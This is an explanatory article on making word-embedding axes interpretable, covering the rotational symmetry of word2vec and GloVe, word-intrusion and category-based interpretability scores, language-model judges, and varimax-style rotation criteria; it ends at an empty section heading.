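# Rotating word embeddings or expanding them into sparse codes: two ways to find interpretable axes

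## Why do the axes of a word embedding start out without clear meanings?

A word embedding is a table that assigns each word a vector, a list of usually a few hundred numbers. A computer learns the table from the contexts in which words occur, and words with similar meanings receive similar vectors. Programs for information retrieval, document classification and many other tasks use embeddings as input, and large language models also begin by turning text into vectors. But the individual numbers usually have no clear meaning to a reader, who cannot tell, for example, what the 17th entry for "cherry" measures. Two families of methods try to fix this. One chooses better axes for the same vectors, and the other rewrites each vector as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

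### From counts to dense vectors

Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, formulated by linguists in the 1950s, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The simplest way to apply it is to count how often other words appear near each word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives counts from Wikipedia in which "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times and "computer" twice, while "digital" has "pie" nearby 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times. Each word's row of counts is its vector. An axis is a direction along which each vector has a numerical value. In a table of counts, every axis has an obvious meaning, because the "pie" axis measures how often a word appears near "pie". But the vectors are long, with one entry for each word of the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 in total, and most entries are zero.

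The usual way to compare two words is by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This is the dot product, written u·v, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. On the textbook's counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", the cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

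Modern embeddings squeeze this information into far fewer numbers. The best known method is skip-gram with negative sampling, part of the word2vec software, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, developed at Google. Every word has two vectors, w for its appearances as the central word and c for its appearances as context. The program moves through the text, and for each central word and neighbour it maximises

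log σ(w·c) + Σ log σ(−w·c′),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and the sum runs over a handful of context words c′ drawn at random. Real neighbours therefore end up with high dot products and random pairs with low ones. The resulting vectors support a kind of arithmetic: take "Madrid", subtract "Spain", add "France", and the nearest word is "Paris".

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) instead starts from counts of how often words occur together across the whole corpus. For each pair of words, it fits w·c, plus one constant for each word, to the logarithm of the pair's count.

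### What the given axes look like

The given axes of a word embedding are the coordinates that training produces. In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) trained skip-gram vectors with 300 axes on English Wikipedia. They picked five axes at random and listed the five words with the highest value on each. One list is "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", and another is "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled". In a third, "density" and "census" seem related, but the other three words are "fourier", "editor" and "photos".

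One of the five lists, "score, two, best, three, four", is partly readable and seems to come from an axis for numbers. Park and colleagues report that only a few of the 300 axes are interpretable in this way. That is a judgement by eye, but anyone who has read such lists will recognise it. The same vectors do very well at arithmetic on capitals and countries, so it is puzzling that their axes are so hard to interpret.

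### The symmetry in the training objective

The skip-gram objective depends on the word and context vectors only through the dot products between them. Stack all the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W and all the context vectors as the rows of a matrix C. With 300,000 words and 300 axes, each matrix has 300,000 rows and 300 columns. The product WCᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, is then a table of every dot product between a word and a context word. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that, if the vectors have enough entries, the best value for each dot product w·c is the pointwise mutual information of the pair minus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than chance would predict.

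So the text determines the products. It does not determine the two factors. Let S be any invertible matrix with 300 rows and 300 columns, invertible meaning that another matrix S⁻¹ undoes its effect. Replace W by WS, and replace C by C(S⁻¹)ᵀ. The new table of products is

(WS)(C(S⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W S S⁻¹ Cᵀ = WCᵀ,

which is the old one. Every prediction is the same, and so is the value of the objective. (The replacement for C sometimes appears in print as CS⁻¹, for instance in Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. Without the transpose the identity generally fails unless S is symmetric.) GloVe has the same symmetry, since its extra constants do not involve S. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, treat the matter formally for word2vec, GloVe and the older latent semantic analysis, and conclude that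 each method defines a whole set of equally good solutions. For 300 axes the set has 300 × 300 = 90,000 free numbers.

Most users keep only W, and what they want from it is cosines between words. Here the freedom is smaller. The dot products between words form the table WWᵀ, and after the change this becomes

(WS)(WS)ᵀ = W SSᵀ Wᵀ.

The table stays the same for every word only if SSᵀ is the identity matrix, which means that S is orthogonal. Such a matrix rotates the whole space, perhaps with a reflection, and leaves all lengths, distances and cosines unchanged. Carrington and colleagues show that the only further freedom is to scale everything by one common factor. In an oblique transformation, the new axes need not be at right angles, and cosines can change. The training objective permits both orthogonal and oblique transformations, but a user who relies on cosines can accept only the orthogonal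 ones.

Park and colleagues compared the cosines between word vectors with human ratings of word similarity. The correlation was 0.374 for the original skip-gram vectors and did not change after any of four orthogonal rotations. Four oblique transformations raised it to between 0.417 and 0.422. An oblique transformation can thus improve the score, but it does so by changing which words count as similar.

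### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding places country names at 45° and job titles at 135°, all with length 1. The context word "border", which occurs near countries, has the vector (1, 1). The table gives the coordinates on three sets of axes: the original pair, the same pair rotated by 45°, and an oblique pair that keeps the first original axis and uses the 45° line as the second.

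| | Given axes | Turned by 45° | Oblique change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 1) |
| Job titles | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0) |
| Context word "border" | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| Country · border | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Job · border | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance, country to job | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Cosine, country to job | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

On the second given axis both groups score 0.71, so a list of its top words would mix "italy" with "chairman". On the first, countries stand at one end and jobs at the other, which suggests an opposition that no dictionary contains. After the turn, the first axis is for countries and the second is for jobs. Each word is large on one axis and each axis is large for one group, a pattern that psychologists call simple structure. No distance has changed. The matrix that does this is

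Q = (1/√2) × [1 −1; 1 1],

with the semicolon separating its two rows, and a reader can check that (0.71, 0.71)Q = (1, 0) and QᵀQ = I. Because Q is orthogonal, (Q⁻¹)ᵀ is Q itself, and the context vectors simply turn along with the word vectors.

The oblique column has the same two products with "border", so the training objective has the same value for it as for the other columns. But countries and jobs, which were at right angles, now point in partly opposite directions.

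Park and colleagues plot a real case much like this one, using their skip-gram vectors for five countries and five official posts. They chose the words that scored highest on two axes they had already rotated, so the plot illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

With 300 axes the mixing is worse. If there are 300 readable directions, all at right angles, and training produces them randomly rotated, then a word vector of length 1 that lies wholly along one of them typically scores about 1/√300, or 0.06, on each axis, with a random sign. The highest-scoring words on an axis are those that happen to collect many small contributions of the same sign, so "mining" and "footballer" can end up side by side.

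### How much freedom remains in practice

Training does not leave all 90,000 numbers free. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) analyses a close approximation to word2vec and shows that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in training, keeps the difference WᵀW − CᵀC constant. If the two matrices start out balanced, they therefore stay balanced, which rules out stretching one against the other. A penalty on the length of the vectors also limits the possible solutions. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) points out that this penalty makes the best solution unique only up to a rotation, so all orientations of the embedding remain equally good.

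Yrjänäinen and colleagues also remove the freedom to rotate the solution. They fix as many context vectors as there are axes at values chosen in advance, and prove that the rest of the solution is then unique. This helps statisticians who want error bars on single coordinates, but it does not make the coordinates readable, because the fixed values are only a convention and any invertible matrix would do.

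Karkada and colleagues call the remaining rotations "semantically-irrelevant", which is correct for distances and cosines. They show, for example, that the names of the months lie on a loop in the embedding space, in calendar order. Rotating the space preserves the loop but changes which coordinates it runs across, and this matters to a person who wants to read the coordinates one at a time.

Retraining a model reveals how arbitrary its axes are. Zobnin showed that if two runs of a method give nearly the same cosines, their word matrices differ by a nearly orthogonal factor. Zobnin then trained the same model twice on Russian Wikipedia and collected the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each axis. The two runs' original axes shared far fewer of these words than the leading axes that the same rule later picked out in each run, so a label for an original axis in the first run would have been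 of little use in the second.

This argument has a gap, because the procedure that optimises the objective need not share the objective's symmetry. Stanford NLP notes that GloVe's multiplications happen coordinate by coordinate, which leaves the separate dimensions little room to mix. Experiments are needed to determine whether such details favour particular axes, giving the embedding what researchers call a privileged basis. The algebra shows only that nothing in the objective rewards readable axes, and it does not guarantee that a readable set exists.

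### Two strategies

The first strategy is to keep the number of axes and choose better ones. If training produces an arbitrary rotation, one can look for a more interpretable rotation afterwards without retraining. This requires a rule for judging which rotation is better. Some rules use only the vectors, such as varimax, which comes from factor analysis in psychology; others use labelled words or pairs of opposites to specify what an axis should measure. As long as the change is orthogonal, it preserves the cosine similarity between every pair of words. In a 300-dimensional embedding, this strategy looks for 300 directions along which words across the whole vocabulary differ in ways a person can name. A language has more than 300 distinctions worth naming, but the space has room for only 300 directions at right angles to one another.

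The second strategy is to use many more directions and let only a few be active for each word. In the version that Park and colleagues compared with rotation, the vectors grow from 300 entries to 3,000. This sparse overcomplete code represents each word, such as "chairman", as a sum of a few of the 3,000 directions. A direction that matters for only a few dozen words can have its own entry, whereas a rotation has only 300 axes. The 3,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 300 dimensions, so this is not a rotation, and the cosines between the new vectors may not match the old ones.

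## How can one tell whether an axis means something?

Both strategies are supposed to produce axes that a person can interpret. Reading a few word lists is a weak test of this, because people are good at inventing themes. A reader could decide, for example, that "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled" is about small English towns. Researchers have therefore tried to measure interpretability. Some ask judges to pick out a word that does not belong, some compute distances between vectors, and some compare axes with words that people have already sorted into categories.

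### Spotting the intruder

Chang and colleagues introduced the word intrusion test in 2009 in research on topic models, which are programs that find themes in collections of documents. The experimenter takes the top words of one axis, adds an intruder that does not belong, shuffles the list and asks a judge to find the intruder. In an example from Park and colleagues, the top words are "daughter", "wife", "sister", "mother" and "son", and the intruder is "bigram". If judges keep finding the intruder, the other words must share something that people can recognise.

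The intruder comes from the lower half of the axis so that it doesn't fit with the top words. It must also be in the top 10% of some other axis, which excludes words that have no strong values on any axis. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used the same rule, with four top words and three judges for each test. Judges can still identify the intruder by its frequency, since a rare word stands out among common ones. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), a study of topic models, restricts the choice of intruders to remove this cue.

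Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, tested both ends of each original axis of a 512-axis skip-gram embedding, for a total of 1,024 tests. The average judge found the intruder among five words in 317 tests, or 31%, which is poor given that guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If judges always succeed on readable lists and guess on the rest, about one list in seven was readable. All three judges agreed on the true intruder in 90 tests but agreed on a wrong word in 120, so the patterns they saw often had nothing to do with the axis.

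Even ideal axes would score below 100% on this version of the test. Musil and Mareček also used independent component analysis (ICA), which equalises the variances of the axes and then rotates them to be as statistically independent as possible. On most of the resulting axes, almost all the words with strong values lay on one side. If only one end of each axis is interpretable, judges who are always right at that end and guess at the other will score about 60%.

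### Distances instead of judges

Human judges are slow and expensive. Park and colleagues had many sets of axes to compare, so they replaced the judges with a calculation, the distance ratio, which they adapted from earlier work by Sun and colleagues. Let dist be the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. For an axis with k top words w₁, …, wₖ and an intruder v,

D(intra) = Σ dist(wᵢ, wⱼ) / k(k − 1), summed over all ordered pairs of different top words,

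D(inter) = Σ dist(wᵢ, v) / k, summed over the top words,

distance ratio = D(inter) / D(intra).

Suppose an axis has three top words, and the cosines between them are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The distances, each one minus the cosine, are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and average 0.4. If the intruder's cosines with the three words are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, its distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and average 0.9. The ratio of the two averages is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. When the top words are unrelated, they are about as far from one another as from the intruder, and the ratio is close to 1. Park and colleagues used five top words and averaged the ratio over all axes. The original axes of their skip-gram vectors scored 1.258, and their best rotation scored 1.596.

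The ratio uses distances from the embedding under test, so it counts two nearby words as a good match even if training put them close together for a reason no reader would recognise.

A rotation can also raise the ratio through arithmetic alone. If two word vectors of length 1 both score 0.6 on an axis, that axis adds 0.36 to their cosine, so they are fairly close unless their other coordinates cancel it. A method that gathers large values on a few axes will therefore tend to get high ratios, whatever the words are. For three of their four orthogonal rotations, Park and colleagues found that the ratio of an axis had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.85 with the average size of its top words' values. They concluded that larger values mean higher interpretability, but some of this correlation follows from the formula.

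Small choices in the procedure also affect the score. Park and colleagues first scored only the positive end of each axis. When they instead chose whichever end had the larger values, the score of their best rotation rose from 1.596 to 2.442, although no vector had changed. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) uses ten intruders for each axis and takes a median, so one extreme distance has less influence. This reduces noise but does not remove the circularity. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) measures distances between vectors after ICA. Because ICA rescales the data, these are not the original distances, and a comparison with the original axes would measure distance in two different ways.

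Any score based on distances between pairs of words has a further problem, because which word is the intruder can depend on the theme. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "apple", "orange" and "android", where the intruder is "android" if the theme is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems. A person works out the theme from the whole list, but an embedding has only one distance between "apple" and "android", whatever the theme.

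### Comparing axes with categories

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, wanted an automatic measure that still relied on human judgement. They started from 168 online word lists made for teaching. They removed lists that only grouped words by part of speech or seemed too specific, such as good luck symbols, and kept only words among the 50,000 most frequent in English Wikipedia. The resulting dataset, SEMCAT, has 110 categories and 6,559 different words. The average category has 91 words, so many words must belong to more than one category. The categories are looser than those of a dictionary. For example, "cooking" includes "bake", "dough" and "oil".

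They then trained GloVe vectors with 300 axes on Wikipedia and measured how far each category stands apart from the rest of the vocabulary on each axis. A category's average alone doesn't show this. Job words average 0.38 on axis 221, but the whole vocabulary averages 0.37 there, so the axis barely separates job words from other words. On axis 57, the difference is much larger, with job words averaging 0.44 and the vocabulary −0.05. Sometimes the spread matters more than the average. On axis 133, car words average −0.08, close to the vocabulary's −0.04, but their standard deviation is only 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the vocabulary.

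The Bhattacharyya distance combines both kinds of difference. If the category's values have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, the values of all other words have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂, and both sets follow a normal distribution, the distance is

B = ¼ ln[¼(σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)] + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The first term is zero when the spreads are equal, and the second is zero when the means are equal. For car words on axis 133, using the mean and spread of the whole vocabulary in place of those of the other words, the first term is about 0.161 and the second only 0.003. The assumption of normality is reasonable because a statistical test found no departure from it on 255 of the 300 axes and only small departures on the other 45.

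The distances for all axes and categories form a 300 × 110 table of weights, ranging from 0 to 0.63. Most categories are spread over many axes. If the axes had clear meanings that matched the categories, each row and column would instead have a few large weights and many near zero. Axis 2 stands out for the sciences, but axis 45 has large weights for housing, rooms and the sciences, and axis 6 has small weights for many categories. Mathematics depends mainly on a few axes, while animals and tools are spread widely.

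A weight in this table also doesn't quite measure how readable an axis is. Car words have a sizeable weight on axis 133 because they lie close together near its middle, so they would not appear among its top words.

Şenel and colleagues trained GloVe again from a different random start and found a nearly identical pattern, apart from the order of the axes. They compared the number of peaks and the total strength of each category, so the result does not establish that both runs produced the same axes.

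### Turning the weights into new axes

Şenel and colleagues also used the table of weights to build new axes. They rescaled each GloVe axis to mean 0 and variance 1, and scaled each category's weights to add up to 1. They then made a weight negative wherever the category's mean on that axis was below that of the other words. Multiplying the rescaled word vectors by these weights gives each word 110 new values, one for each category. As a simpler alternative, they took the dot product of each original word vector with the average vector of each category.

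If the new axes capture categories and not only the listed words, weights computed from 60% of a category's words should place the remaining 40% near the top of that category's axis. In this test, more of the held-out words appeared near the top with the Bhattacharyya weights than with the category centres. Keeping only the 25 largest weights for each category still gave better results than the centres at every setting.

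They also proposed an interpretability score that can rate any set of axes. For axis i and category j it is

IS(i, j) = 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ.

Here Sⱼ is the set of words in the category, nⱼ is the number of words in it, Vᵢ(λnⱼ) is the set of λnⱼ words at one end of the axis, and the bars denote the number of words that are in both sets. With λ = 5 and a category of 91 words, the score is the percentage of those 91 words that appear among the 455 words at that end. A smaller λ makes the test stricter. The score of an axis is its highest score across both ends and all categories, and the score of the embedding is the average over its axes.

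The table gives the results for λ = 5. For the first two columns, Şenel and colleagues scored the same axes using only a random selection of the categories.

| | 30 categories | 70 categories | All 110 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GloVe, given axes | 8.4 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Projection on category centres | 30.3 | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| Projection on Bhattacharyya weights | 38.9 | 59.0 | 71.3 |

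The scores of 51.5 and 71.3 mostly measure how well a projection recovers words that went into it, because both spaces are built from the same categories used to score them. The test with held-out words is much better evidence that the method works.

GloVe and the random vectors were both made without SEMCAT, so comparing GloVe's 12.0 with the random vectors' 5.1 is fairer. The difference suggests that GloVe's original axes carry a little readable meaning. However, the random vectors contain no information about words, so this comparison is no substitute for comparing GloVe with a random rotation of its own vectors.

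The table also shows that the score falls when meanings are missing from the list. With 30 categories instead of 110, the score in the last row drops from 71.3 to 38.9, although the axes are the same. An axis for metals is just as readable when the list has no category for metals. Missing categories must also lower the scores of axes that an unsupervised method discovers. Musil and Mareček found one for the surnames of famous people called David, which a list made for schools is unlikely to include.

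Şenel and colleagues reply that 110 categories are nearly enough, because GloVe's score rises more and more slowly as categories are added, and the last 20 add only 0.6 points. I find this only partly convincing, since the added categories come from the same collection of word lists.

 That says little about the kinds of meaning that the whole collection leaves out.

### Training GloVe towards categories

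A projection on categories distorts the embedding, because the new axes are not at right angles. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, put the categories into the training instead. They drew 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus and assigned one group to each axis of GloVe. Whenever a word belongs to the group of an axis, the training objective includes an extra cost, 0.1 × g(x), where x is the word's value on that axis and

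g(x) = ½e⁻²ˣ for x < 0.5, and g(x) = 1/(4ex) otherwise.

The loss falls as x rises, so training pushes the word up its assigned axis. Because the loss depends on individual coordinates, rotating the embeddings generally changes it, which removes the rotational symmetry of the original objective.

The groups contain only 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, but the ordinary GloVe objective moves other words along with them. For example, "insurgency" and "mujahideen" rise on the warfare axis, although neither is in its group. The method can also raise the wrong words. The taste axis has "polish" at the top and "warsaw" and "kraków" further down, because the embedding has a single vector for "polish" and "Polish".

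Five people took a word intrusion test that mixed questions from the ordinary GloVe embedding and the new one. They found the intruder on about 28% of the GloVe axes and 71% of the new ones. The intrusion result is stronger evidence than the SEMCAT scores of the earlier projections, because the judges were people and had no category list to match. Accuracy on analogies stayed about the same.

The study uses a revised category score that gives credit for matching part of a category, so its numbers are not comparable with those in the table above. With a minimum of five words, ordinary GloVe scores 29.2 and the new embedding 65.2. But simply projecting GloVe on the vectors of 300 random words gives 47.6, since an axis that measures similarity to "violin" will probably have other instruments near the top. This projection reduces accuracy on analogies about meaning from 78.9% to 2.8%. A high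 category score is therefore easy to get if the rest of the embedding does not have to be preserved. The score also does not penalise axes that repeat one another.

### Language models as judges

Language models now make it practical to run intrusion tests on thousands of axes. Musil and Mareček tried this with GPT-3.5 and found, as with their human judges, that the ICA axes were more readable than the original ones. Because the model favoured words at certain positions in the list, they ran each test five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers.

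Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared automated judgments with human ones more closely. They studied sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that learn a sparse overcomplete code for the activations of another network. Since these activations depend on context, each test used five short passages instead of single words. Four of the passages activated an axis and one did not. Across 56 axes, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a correlation of 0.84 with that of the human judges, who were the researchers themselves. A score based on distances between the passages' embeddings had a correlation of only 0.48. This score differs from the distance ratio and used a small embedding model that could not focus on the relevant word, but the result is a reason to prefer language models to distances.

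Tests that use only an axis's top words cannot show whether a moderate value means a weaker form of the same thing or something else. Paulo and Belrose also tested weaker activations by dividing the activating passages into ten bands by strength and drawing all four in each test from one band. People found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the strongest bands. The language model was also less accurate in the weak bands but still well above chance, so these axes keep some meaning below their top values.

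In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) had human annotators label ICA axes in language models. In unclear cases, the annotators also read examples from the middle of the axis, near zero and on the opposite side. They then wrote sentences that should activate the axis and similar ones that should not. For an axis labelled "after", "The puppy ran after the ball" gave a value of −22.7, while the same sentence with "through" gave 1.5. Because a label can fail this kind of test, it is more informative than a theme read into five top words.

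A language model may also pass an intrusion test by using a superficial cue. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested axes from a model that predicts protein structure. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in 34.3% of 5,640 tests. A rule that considered only which amino acids appeared at the highlighted positions was right in 36.3%, and 16 of the 17 axes that passed with the judge also passed with the rule. The judge had been instructed to start from the amino acids, which may explain part of this. In tests on words, spelling or part of speech could be a similar cue. Jedryszek and Crook recommend intruders that match the other examples on the obvious cue.

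They also found that the setup can make a meaningful axis look unreadable. On 20 axes known to stand for single amino acids, the judge scored 17% when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 97% when the limit was 512. Testing the setup on known axes like these is a useful check before concluding that an axis is unreadable.

Even with better judges, a readable axis may not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each axis, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the axis would be active. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores. The axes from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular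 tokens, a pattern that is easy to describe but doesn't require the network to learn anything. When Heap and colleagues replaced each input token's vector with fresh noise, the scores fell to about chance, so much of the readable structure was probably already present in the text.

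## How does varimax-style rotation find axes without labels?

Without labels, a rule for choosing a rotation can use only the numbers in the table of vectors. Psychologists began working on such rules in the 1930s because factor analysis, their main tool for studying tests and questionnaires, does not determine a unique set of axes, and neither does word2vec. The rules don't depend on what the rows of the table represent, so they apply to words as easily as to exam questions.

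### Simple structure in questionnaires

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many test items with a few hidden factors. It produces a table with a row for each item and a column for each factor. Each entry, called a loading, measures how strongly the item depends on the factor. Any orthogonal rotation of the columns explains the correlations equally well. Park and colleagues illustrate this with six questions for engineering students, three about how well prepared they felt to solve problems and three about their interest in the subject.

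| Question | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 0.759 | −0.389 | 0.830 | 0.153 |
| Thinking up solutions | 0.784 | −0.392 | 0.861 | 0.157 |
| Detailing how to implement one | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.888 | 0.146 |
| Finding topics interesting | 0.630 | 0.521 | 0.194 | 0.793 |
| Finding problems interesting | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.149 | 0.901 |
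| Being fascinated by engineering | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.158 | 0.906 |

Before the rotation, all six questions have large loadings on the first factor, while on the second, the preparation questions and the interest questions have loadings of opposite sign. Rotating the factors by about 37° gives each group of questions its own factor, much as the 45° rotation did for countries and jobs.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone called this kind of pattern simple structure and in 1947 listed five rules for recognising it. Every row should contain at least one zero, and every column at least as many zeros as there are factors. The remaining rules compare columns in pairs and require, among other things, that few rows have non-zero entries in both. Browne (2001) points out in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that a row can satisfy the first rule and still have several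 large entries. Most of the automatic methods that followed aim for a stricter pattern, in which each row has only one non-zero entry. That is a demanding standard for words, since "chairman", for example, refers at once to a person, a job and a company.

### Kaiser's varimax

At first, psychologists rotated their tables by hand, which could take weeks or months, and chose each rotation using what they knew about the test items. Henry Kaiser later wrote, "Scientifically, of course, this was nonsense". In 1953 and 1954, four publications independently proposed automatic rules that proved equivalent and became known as quartimax. *The Varimax Criterion for Analytic Rotation in Factor Analysis* (Kaiser, 1958) compared quartimax with a new rule.

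A retrospective on the website of the journal Psychometrika explains the reasoning. Quartimax maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each row. This gives each item a few large loadings, but they can all fall in the same column, which produces a "general factor" on which every item depends. Kaiser therefore took the variance within each column instead. If xᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, and there are n rows, varimax maximises

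V = Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²)² ].

The part in square brackets is the variance of the squared entries in column j. It is high when a few entries are large and the rest are near zero. In the questionnaire, V rises from 0.02 to 0.26.

Because the criterion uses fourth powers, a row twice as long as another counts sixteen times as much. Kaiser therefore rescaled all rows to length 1 before rotating, and this version became standard. Park and colleagues describe no such step for their word vectors. If they left it out, the longest vectors had the most influence on the directions of the axes.

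Kaiser thought a rotation should ultimately be judged by whether the same factors would appear if the psychologist added other tests. For word embeddings, this would mean that the axes stay the same when the vocabulary changes. Kaiser proved that varimax has this property only for the case of two pure clusters, and the *Psychometrika* retrospective notes that the proof would work equally well for a rotation that minimized V.

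Charles Spearman and others objected to rotating factors because the data seem to give no reason to choose one rotation over another. Rohe and Zeng (2022), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, reply that the right rotation can be estimated from the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates to uncorrelated axes ordered by how much the data vary along them. Rohe and Zeng show that PCA followed by varimax recovers the hidden factors of a broad class of statistical models.

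But varimax can also miss readable axes that exist. Browne describes a data set in which Thurstone computed 26 quantities from three measurements of thirty imaginary boxes. Thurstone recovered the three measurements by rotating the factors by hand, with the answer in mind, but varimax fails to recover them. Only three of the 26 quantities depend on a single measurement, so the data are far from the pattern that varimax is designed to find. Climate data suit the method better. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, describe earlier work that used PCA and varimax to find regional weather patterns, and they consider it reasonable to assume that each place belongs to just one region. Words probably lie somewhere between these cases.

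### First uses on text

Latent semantic analysis, an early kind of embedding, compresses a table of how often each word appears in each document into a smaller number of factors. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues introduced it in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), using the vocabulary of factor analysis but deliberately leaving out the rotation. They used about 100 factors to search for documents. Because a search depends only on the similarities between vectors, they didn't need to describe the factors in words.

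Evangelopoulos (2013), in *Latent semantic analysis*, applies varimax rotation to three factors from 15 journal abstracts, five each from decision making, linguistics and philosophy. After rotation, the top word stems are "decision-" on the first factor, "languag-" on the second and "concept-" on the third. Every abstract loads at least 0.32 on the factor for its own field and at most 0.25 on the others. The test was easy because Evangelopoulos picked three clearly different fields and kept exactly three factors. Of three abstracts not used in the analysis, two scored highest on the right factor, while the one on decision making scored slightly higher on the linguistics factor.

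### A family of rules

Crawford and Ferguson (1970), in *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation*, brought quartimax, varimax and several other rules into one formula, which Park and colleagues later applied to word embeddings. It has one term for rows and another for columns:

R = Σ xᵢⱼ² xᵢₗ², summed over every word i and all ordered pairs of different axes j and l,

C = Σ xᵢⱼ² xₖⱼ², summed over every axis j and all ordered pairs of different words i and k,

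f = (1 − κ)R + κC.

The best rotation has the smallest f. R is small when each word has few large coordinates, and C is small when each axis has few words with large coordinates. κ, which is between 0 and 1, sets the relative weights of R and C in f.

For orthogonal rotations, the row term has a simpler meaning. If a word has coordinates a and b, then

(a² + b²)² = a⁴ + b⁴ + 2a²b².

The left side is the fourth power of the vector's length, which an orthogonal rotation does not change. The last term, 2a²b², is the word's contribution to R. So R falls by exactly as much as the sum of the fourth powers rises, and it is lowest when that sum is highest. The same holds with 300 coordinates.

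In the two-dimensional example, the four coordinates of one country and one job on the given axes are all 0.71 or −0.71. The fourth power of each is 0.25, so the sum is 1. After the 45° turn, the coordinates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum rises to 2, the maximum for two vectors of length 1, and R drops from 1 to 0.

The same algebra works down the columns. Let P be the sum of all the fourth powers, and let tⱼ be the total of the squared coordinates on axis j. Then C = Σ tⱼ² − P, and minimising f comes to the same thing as maximising

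P − κ Σ tⱼ².

Every rule in the family rewards large fourth powers, and κ determines how heavily it penalises axes with unequal totals. The sum of all the totals is fixed, so Σ tⱼ² is smallest when every axis has the same total. With κ = 0 there is no penalty and the rule is quartimax, which is why quartimax can produce a general factor. When Crawford and Ferguson rotated four factors from 24 psychological tests, quartimax gave the largest factor a total of 6.25 out of about 11.4, compared with 3.50 for varimax.

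Park and colleagues used four rules from the family. The table gives each rule's formula for κ and the resulting value for 306,491 words and 300 axes.

| Rule | κ for n words and m axes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | 0 | 0 |
| Varimax | 1/n | 0.0000033 |
| Parsimax | (m − 1)/(n + m − 2) | 0.00097 |
| Factor parsimony | 1 | 1 |

Crawford and Ferguson designed parsimax to weight the row and column terms equally, after adjusting for the number of products in each. Park and colleagues report its κ as 10⁻⁴, but their own formula gives about 10⁻³. This may be only a misprint, or they may have run the rotation with the smaller value.

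Varimax's κ is so small that the rule looks identical to quartimax, but the column term contains far more products than the row term, which makes up for much of the difference in weight. If all word vectors have length 1, P is about 3,000 for randomly turned axes and can never exceed 306,491. If the axes' totals vary by about half their average, varimax's penalty is roughly 255 higher than it would be with equal totals, and parsimax's is 76,000 higher. Varimax and quartimax are therefore nearly the same as long as no axis becomes much larger than the rest. Unlike quartimax, varimax would heavily penalise an axis that absorbed most of the vectors.

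### Searching for the best rotation

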